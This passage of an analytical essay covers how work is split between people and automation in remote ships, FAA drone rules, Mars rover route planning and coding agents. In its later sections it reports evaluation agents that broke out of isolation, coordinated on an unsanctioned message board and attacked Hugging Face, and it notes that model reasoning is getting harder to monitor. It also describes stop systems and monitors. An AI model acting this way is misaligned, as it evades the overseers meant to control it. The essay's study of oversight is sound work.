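Naming a master makes it easy to find out who answers for a ship, but doesn't ensure that the master can control it. The code doesn't limit how many crewless ships one master may be responsible for. It leaves staffing to governments, noting for example that a control centre approved for one ship may need a fresh review before it takes on a second. If two ships had emergencies at once, one master could be answerable for both but able to deal with only one. That would make the master a moral crumple zone unless the approved staffing provided enough help.

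### The ship's form applied to a cargo drone

The code doesn't apply to drones, but its table is easy to borrow. Four rows for the delivery phase could look like this:

| Function | Mode | Who performs it, and where | Who supervises it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the landing | Remotely operated | Operator, at the control station | Battalion staff, if the operator asks |
| Fly the last 20 metres, good link | Remotely operated | Operator, at the control station | Software on the drone, which warns of obstacles |
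| Fly the last 20 metres, no link | Autonomous | Software, on the drone | Nobody |
| Recall another drone during the landing | Autonomous | Software, at the control station | Operator, after the landing |

The third row shows a gap that could go unnoticed under a general promise of human oversight. The fourth row has a similar problem, because an operator who checks a recall two minutes later can learn from it but may be too late to reverse it.

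A designer who wanted to avoid writing "nobody" in the last column could enter a second program instead. The code's definition of an agent allows software to supervise software, and for one system, the ship's stability monitor, it explicitly accepts either an independent supervising function or a human operator. A second program could be an improvement if it used a different sensor and could stop the release. But a person would still have no control over the last 20 metres, so a drone unit should add a column for whether a human can intervene and how quickly.

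With five phases, the four functions in the earlier phase table and two modes, the full record would have up to 40 rows. Covering normal, abnormal and emergency situations could bring the total to 120. Many rows would be empty or identical, but somebody would have to check that they were. A crew under fire will not consult a table that long, so operators need a short card for each phase, with the complete record kept for designers, trainers and investigators.

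A record of the plan also can't establish what happened. An approved table may assign the recall of drones in transit to the operator, but on a busy night the operator may accept every suggestion from the software without reading it. The ship code therefore also calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct operations, including automated decisions, and kept for at least 30 days. Comparing the log with the table would show where practice had departed from the plan. The log might show that the operator approved a recall, but not whether they had thought about it.

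So far, the case for the record rests mostly on common sense. Companies have had only a few months to use the voluntary code, so no results yet show that ships with these records have fewer accidents. The benefit is easier to see in design reviews, where an empty supervision column gives people a specific gap to debate.

### Roles in the American drone rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has put more weight on roles. In August 2025 it proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. FAA (2025) lists deliveries, farming, surveying and several other civilian uses. The proposal does not cover military supply flights in Ukraine, but a company delivering medicine with five drones would face many of the same staffing questions.

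The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions for operators that need a full operating certificate because of the size, weight, speed or number of their drones. The operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance and training. Flight coordinators oversee the flights directly and intervene if necessary. In supervisory control terms, the flight coordinator is the supervisor and the operations supervisor is a manager.

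Neither would need a pilot's certificate, although some of the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their load. This makes sense if the job no longer involves piloting. A coordinator who watches ten automatic deliveries needs to recognise trouble and choose a response, and may never use the skills that a conventional pilot's test concentrates on. They would still need training, and Nilsson (2025) notes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's guide to the proposal, that this would have to cover the aircraft's limits, the equipment and the rules for the airspace.

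The ship code, by contrast, requires remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to those in the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. This keeps traditional knowledge in the control room, but perhaps only for a while. Governments may count remote work as sea service when operators renew their certificates, so a future master could stay qualified for years without going to sea. Bainbridge worried that a second generation of operators would lack the first generation's manual experience, and that concern applies here despite the stricter entry requirements.

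The two sets of rules also differ on responsibility. Nilsson describes the American proposal as moving it from an individual pilot in command to the organisation. In Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, industry leaders welcome the shift because they think it relieves pilots of undue liability. It seems fair that an organisation should answer for the software, staffing levels and training it chooses, since a coordinator with too many drones may not have chosen the number.

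But the arrangement could fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition if the operations supervisor alone accepted responsibility but only the coordinators knew the drones' weaknesses. Naming the roles would prevent this only if the coordinators' duties included telling the supervisor about those weaknesses. The ship's master is easier to identify, but may have less influence than the company over the decisions that make a voyage dangerous.

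The proposed flight records would include the names of the people assigned to each flight. If a drone went astray, the records would identify its coordinator, but not whether the coordinator or the software chose the new route. The ship code's table better records whether a person or software performs a function. A useful record for the cargo drones would combine names, functions and a log of actual decisions.

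### How many drones each coordinator may have

Under the proposed Part 108, according to Nilsson, an operator must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The proposed rule sets no single number of drones for all coordinators, and the FAA would assess proposals to fly several drones case by case.

This is better than a fixed ratio, because fan-out changes with the phase. For the cargo drones, a limit set for quiet transit would be too high during delivery, and one set for delivery would leave the operator idle for most of transit. Assessing emergencies as well as normal flight should also discourage companies from quoting a number that works only in quiet conditions.

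But the flexible rule is harder to apply consistently. Two companies could get different limits for similar operations because they chose different emergencies for their tests. The FAA could reduce this problem by standardising the tests instead of the limits. For example, it could require every applicant to show what happens when one drone loses its link, when two report faults at the same time, and when bad weather forces the whole fleet to turn back.

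The proposal also limits fleet size under its simpler permits. Nilsson's guide gives limits ranging from one aircraft to 100, with no limit for some operations. These limits apply to the organisation, so they don't determine how many drones one person may supervise. In a company with 100 drones, each coordinator would have an average of two drones if there were 50 coordinators, and 25 if there were four.

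### Taking away the sticks

The most disputed idea about the person's role is simplified user interaction, a term used in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). Software flies the drone, and the person gives it a few high-level commands instead of steering. A coordinator might tell it to hold, divert or land.

The case for this design is strongest when a manual takeover would come late, or over a link that may be contributing to the problem. A drone that holds its position by itself is probably safer than one flown by a confused person. Removing manual control also leaves the coordinator more attention for the other drones.

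Parts of the drone industry objected to losing manual control. An inspector may want to look behind a particular bridge girder, and a rescue team may need to follow someone through trees, which a planned route can't do. In the Ukrainian ministry's cargo system, the operator takes the controls for the last few minutes, so a rule built around simple commands would fit the transit phase of that mission but not its delivery.

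DARPA's robotics contest gives the objectors some support. IHMC's operator seldom controlled the robot's joints individually, but needed that option to succeed in most of the hose runs. But that robot stood on the ground with one operator watching it, so the result is weaker evidence for giving stick control to a coordinator with ten drones in the air.

A more sensible rule would tie manual control to the phase and the conditions. An operator could have manual control during a close inspection if the link is good, they have practised recently and they have no other drones to watch, but not when the drone is in transit 40 kilometres away. The code for ships already allows a function to have different modes in different phases, and a drone rule could do the same.

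The final American rule had not appeared by 8 December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the FAA has changed this part. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the agency missed a congressional deadline the day before and that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA had reopened public comments in January on right of way and on equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible, but not on manual control.

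The dispute over right of way also concerns who does what. Under the proposed Part 108 rule, drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would sometimes have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports.

The proposal would move some of the work of avoiding a collision from the drone's operator and software to the pilot of another aircraft, who may struggle to see a small drone. AOPA, an association of private aircraft owners and pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid other aircraft whether or not those aircraft broadcast. A chart that lists only the operator, the coordinator and the drone would not show this transfer. The record of who does what should include outsiders whenever a design relies on them to act.

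### What could carry across domains

The form of a standard often travels better than its contents. Ships, drones and ground robots can all use the same headings for a record even though the entries differ:

| Part of a standard | Use in other domains | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The four kinds of control action | Good | Little, since a drone and a ship both need information, analysis, decisions and action |
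| A table by phase, function and mode | Good | The phases, and a column for whether people can intervene in time |
| Clear transfer of control | Good | The time allowed, from minutes on a ship to seconds in the air |
| Fallback states | Good as a requirement | The states themselves, because a drone can't drop anchor |
| Standard messages | Partial | Commands whose meaning depends on the vehicle, such as "stop" |
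| One responsible person | Partial | Who that is, and how many machines they may answer for |
| Machines per supervisor | Poor | Almost everything, including the phase, the display and the likely emergencies |

A common vocabulary would help most where different machines work together. If a cargo ship launched delivery drones near a port, the ship's officers and the drone coordinators would need to mean the same thing by "I have control". They could use different displays and hold different qualifications, but they would need to agree on what a drone does if the ship enters a fallback state, because the drones' landing place may move if the ship leaves its planned position.

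A single standard for all three subjects would be harder to justify. Interface messages need exact definitions and tests by software engineers. Roles depend on law and employment, which differ between countries and between an army and a delivery company. If one document covered both, adding a new type of sensor message could require renegotiating who is responsible for a death. Separate standards can share a few definitions and still be revised at different rates.

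### Whether standards obstruct a changing division of work

A written allocation can still change during a mission. IMO allows a ship's mode of operation to change between voyage phases if the ship's approved concept of operations includes the procedure and criteria for changing. A drone unit could likewise approve in advance a rule that software takes over recalls whenever the operator begins a landing. The allocation could even include a switch triggered by the operator's heart rate, provided the unit wrote down the threshold, the task that would pass to software and how the operator would get it back.

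Plays such as "Detour" are harder to list because an operator can combine them in many ways. Approving every combination would defeat their purpose. A regulator could instead approve their limits, such as the area, the battery reserve and the decisions that software may never take over. The log would then have to show which play was active, since an investigator couldn't work out from the table alone who was supposed to be doing what at minute 29.

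Other rules could block useful arrangements by accident. The ship code's ban on control from several locations at once is sensible for handovers, but read strictly, it could also prevent software on board and a person ashore from steering together. In the experiment by George and colleagues, shared steering helped drivers react to a failure. That result may not hold for ships, because a remote link adds delay, but a standard should allow shared steering to be tested on them.

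The requirements are most burdensome when changes are unplanned. When a ship's hardware, software, operation or management changes, the code calls for a review of the concept of operations. If the original assumptions no longer hold, the company has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the government may decide how much work that involves. Some software updates can also require another survey. A few weeks of checking is a short delay for a ship that will sail for decades, but a drone unit may need to change its software within days because the enemy has found a new way to jam it.

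Skipping the check would also be dangerous, because a small update can change who really makes a decision. If new software recommends a landing spot where the old version only marked hazards, the operator may start to approve its recommendations without examining them. The table might still list the operator as making the decision, and every message could still comply with the NATO standard.

A drone unit could require stricter approval for changes with more serious consequences. The operator might change the spacing between drones during a flight, within agreed limits. Overnight, after a short simulation, the unit's commander could approve a new division of work for the transit phase. Any change to who confirms the landing site or releases the load would need test flights first, including some with people lying where the detector might miss them.

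## Whether AI that plans and reasons changes the division

Older schemes mostly left planning and interpretation to people. Language-model agents can now do both. These are language models with tools that let them act, such as by running code or sending messages. Given requests from five platoons, an agent could work out which needs water most, plan the flights and explain its choices in clear prose.

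Some people think AI that plans and reasons only moves the boundary between person and machine. In their view, planning was a human job because machines were bad at it, and machines will take it over as they took over holding a course. Others think such AI makes setting goals and checking results more important, because a machine that plans can pursue a badly stated goal a long way before anyone notices. Both sides expect people to do less planning, but they disagree about whether goal-setting and checking will remain human jobs or will be automated next.

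### Planning a drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned mostly by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can steer it live. For 28 years, human drivers had studied the terrain, marked waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the rover the whole plan.

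The news release from NASA, together with NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, shows who did what:

| Step | Who or what did it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the first stretch (10 December) | Human drivers | Used the rover's pictures of the ground ahead |
| Plan the rest | Claude | Used orbital images and slope data to join ten-metre segments into a path, then critiqued and revised it |
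| Check | Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) | Ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, and made minor changes to the route |
| Execute | The rover | Steered around obstacles between waypoints, within zones its software could not leave |
| Review | NASA | Plotted the actual path over the planned one, which it closely matched |

NASA's release says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". This slightly overstates Claude's role, since the drivers planned the first stretch on 10 December and adjusted Claude's work. In one narrow corridor, they divided the route more finely because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed them the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The drivers' advantage in this correction was at least partly better information, which JPL could give Claude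 next time. That supports the view that the boundary between human and machine work is moving.

An earlier episode shows a kind of judgement that is harder to hand over. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that its software could not track its movement. Two drives stopped early. For the third, the planners switched off the usual protection and required the tracking to work only once every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress. An AI planner might propose the same, but someone would still have to accept the risk of relaxing a safeguard on a rover that nobody can repair.

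Human planners also make mistakes. The same team expected a moderately steep hill to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before, but the soil was loose and many drives stopped early. A simulation that assumed firm soil would have missed the problem too. Checking an AI's route in a virtual replica is therefore a weak safeguard against errors that the planner and the replica share.

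Machines had taken over other parts of the rover's work before language models arrived. Until October 2023, the ground team fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. Since then, a search-based program called Onboard Planner has adjusted the schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). Scientists and engineers still request the activities. Maimone and colleagues report that the rover did over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, although in their breakdown by distance, only 75 per cent was in the standard self-driving mode.

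The December drives show that AI can plan a usable route for people to check, but not that it plans better than the human drivers, because there were only two drives and no comparison with human plans for the same ground. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve planning time, but neither NASA nor Anthropic gives measured times for planning or checking.

### A software task in four phases

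Software agents give people more chances to step in. Suppose the cargo drone unit asks an agent to write a program that decides the order in which returning drones land:

| Phase | Person | Agent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Asks for the drone with the least battery to land first | Asks what to do about ties | "Least battery" could mean the lowest percentage or the fewest minutes of flight |
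| Planning | Chooses between two designs | Reads the existing code and proposes the designs | Both designs use the percentage |
| Execution | Watches, or does something else | Writes the program and its tests | The tests repeat the same mistake |
| Review | Reads the summary and approves the program | Reports that every test passed | Nobody asks about the wind |

Suppose drone two has 30 per cent of its battery left and uses five percentage points a minute against a headwind, so it has six minutes of flight left. Drone five has 25 per cent but uses only 2.5 points a minute, so it has ten minutes. The program lands drone five first, even though drone two will run out sooner. A drone operator who can't write code may notice the mistake sooner than a programmer who has never flown a drone.

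*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, divided the work in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

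Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in programming. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15 per cent of sessions ended in verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The rate was 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

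This supports the view that human goal-setting and checking still matter, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Claude judged both the person's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the person, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Passing tests can also count as evidence of success, so the faulty landing program might have been judged a success.

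### From approving actions to interrupting them

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports how this changes with experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |

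Anthropic concludes that experienced Claude users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. In supervisory control, this is a shift from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

The higher interruption rate is only partial evidence that experienced users watch carefully. About 32 per cent of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in only about 3 per cent of turns. The figures also do not measure how many mistakes they miss.

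Claude also stops on its own. The most common reason, accounting for 35 per cent of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is similar to the drone that waits for an answer at 60 metres, except that the agent itself has to detect that it needs help. In the landing program, it would stop only if it detected that "least battery" was ambiguous.

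Having a person approve every action is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Auto mode replaces most approval requests with automatic checks. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that auto mode would still have allowed the action in 11 per cent of the cases Anthropic reported. Automatic checks could handle routine actions and leave a person to approve a few important ones, such as deleting a database.

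Other figures suggest that the boundary between human and machine work is moving in planning too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. The article also says that Claude "matched" the researcher's judgement, which would be a different test. If the scores are the percentage of cases in which Claude chose the better step, Claude went from roughly level with the researchers to clearly ahead in five months.

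In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is evidence of rapid change inside one company, but supervision could mean anything from examining every result to skimming a daily summary.

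### What is new for the supervisor

Conventional automation gives a supervisor readings, alarms and perhaps a recommendation. A language model also gives reasons, which can be just as fluent when they are wrong. An agent might explain that it has sent drone three west "to avoid jamming in the eastern corridor", but the jamming report is from yesterday. A better-written explanation would only make the mistake more convincing, so the operator would need to see the report and its date.

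The explanation may also differ from the reasoning that led to the decision. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite the AI researcher Thore Graepel, who argues that a reasoning system should be able to explain how it actually reached a decision rather than construct an explanation afterwards. Reading the model's written reasoning only partly solves this problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models are doing.

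Long unattended runs give errors more time to build up. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 90 per cent chance of completing ten steps without an error but only a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the problem. A supervisor who returns only at the end also faces the out-of-the-loop problem.

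Very long turns were rare in Anthropic's February study, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The study is nearly a year old, though, and agents can now complete much longer tasks.

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise in parallel. If each agent works for 45 minutes and the person needs 15 minutes to review the result, the basic formula gives a fan-out of four. But agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so agreement among four of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

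Agents can also coordinate in ways their supervisor doesn't expect. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A person who reviewed each agent's work separately could miss such coordination.

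### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI addresses part of this problem with a central system for stopping models, described in *Control Room* (November 2026). The system connects all the company's research workloads in which models produce output, including agents in training and evaluation. After someone decides to stop or pause a job, it halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It works alongside software that monitors models for misbehaviour. The system is designed to stop output if it fails, so that a breakdown doesn't leave models running with no way to stop them.

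The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so the full delay also includes the time to notice a problem and judge how serious it is. OpenAI wrote in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it expected teams to pause an activity if they could not clear a warning within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds would take seven more actions during a 35-second halt, but 360 during a 30-minute investigation. Faster stopping therefore helps most when monitoring is good enough for people to decide quickly.

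Some decisions don't need to wait for a person. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and monitoring automatically stops a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. The stop can be automatic because the limit is clear and people agreed on it beforehand. A person would still have to decide whether an unusual but permitted series of actions was harmful.

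Stopping an agent also can't undo what it has already done, such as sending a message. Stopping suits research because a paused job can usually sit safely on a server, whereas a cargo drone would also need a fallback state that works without its planning software.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards by phase. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. A well-isolated model has less opportunity to do harm. When staff start using a model, the emphasis moves to testing its alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour. After public release, it moves to preventing misuse and misalignment at scale. Control Room has a clear function in each research workload, but OpenAI's description of its speed doesn't show how often people or monitors use it at the right moment.

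### Two proposals for who may decide

Grosvenor and colleagues want to keep language models out of consequential safety decisions. GURU, the system they published in November 2026, arranges specialised AI agents in a hierarchy. Its language models only translate people's wishes into a form the system can use and help people review evidence. Other AI models propose and rank actions, and a separate rules engine blocks any action that breaks a hard limit. A tested physical simulation or algorithm then confirms the action. People set the goals and limits, approve consequential actions and can override the system.

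If the cargo drones used this arrangement, an AI model could suggest a detour, the rules engine would reject any detour that left less than 30 per cent of the battery, and a flight simulation would test the route against the expected wind. That would be safer than telling a language model to be careful with the battery. But rules and physics can't determine which platoon should get water first, and a bad route may pass the simulation if the wind forecast is wrong.

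The hierarchy controlled teams of 200 aircraft, but only in simulation. Grosvenor and colleagues consider their evidence strongest in airflow simulation and space operations. In one test on unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the system raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable answer from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 cases. This shows that the system can make engineering software work more reliably, but it does not show that one person could safely supervise 200 real aircraft. If each aircraft needed one approval every ten minutes, the supervisor would have three seconds for each approval. People would have to approve plans for whole groups, much as they do when they call a play.

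Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, start from the rights to make decisions. Their 9A Framework, from October 2026, covers how to organise, coordinate and evaluate joint scientific work by people and AI. Its first three parts are the activity, the actor who does it and the authority to act on a recommendation. They treat authority as specific to each action. The right to propose an experiment doesn't include the right to approve or stop it, so an AI critic might find a serious flaw in an experiment but lack the authority to halt it.

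This is more precise than recording that a person is "in charge". Zheng and colleagues also distinguish formal authority from influence. If software reduces 40 possible drop points to three and the operator picks one, the operator has formal authority, but the software has rejected 37 points the operator never saw. The level 3 design for choosing a drop point therefore gives software more influence than its label suggests, and a better planner would make this easier to overlook. The operator could check the software's selection by occasionally looking at a few of the rejected points.

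Zheng and colleagues consider human approval real only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. They add that explanations and confidence scores are not enough, because they have not reliably improved joint performance. The rover drivers nearly met these conditions, since they had their own pictures, a simulation and the power to change the route. Someone who approves the landing program because its summary shows that every test passed is far from meeting them.

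The framework is still a proposal. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it by using published descriptions to map who does what in three existing AI research systems. The mapping shows that the categories can describe real systems, but not that they help researchers make better decisions. A laboratory could test whether they do by having some teams use the framework and others their usual procedures, planting the same flaws in the AI's experimental plans, and counting how many each group catches before the experiments begin.
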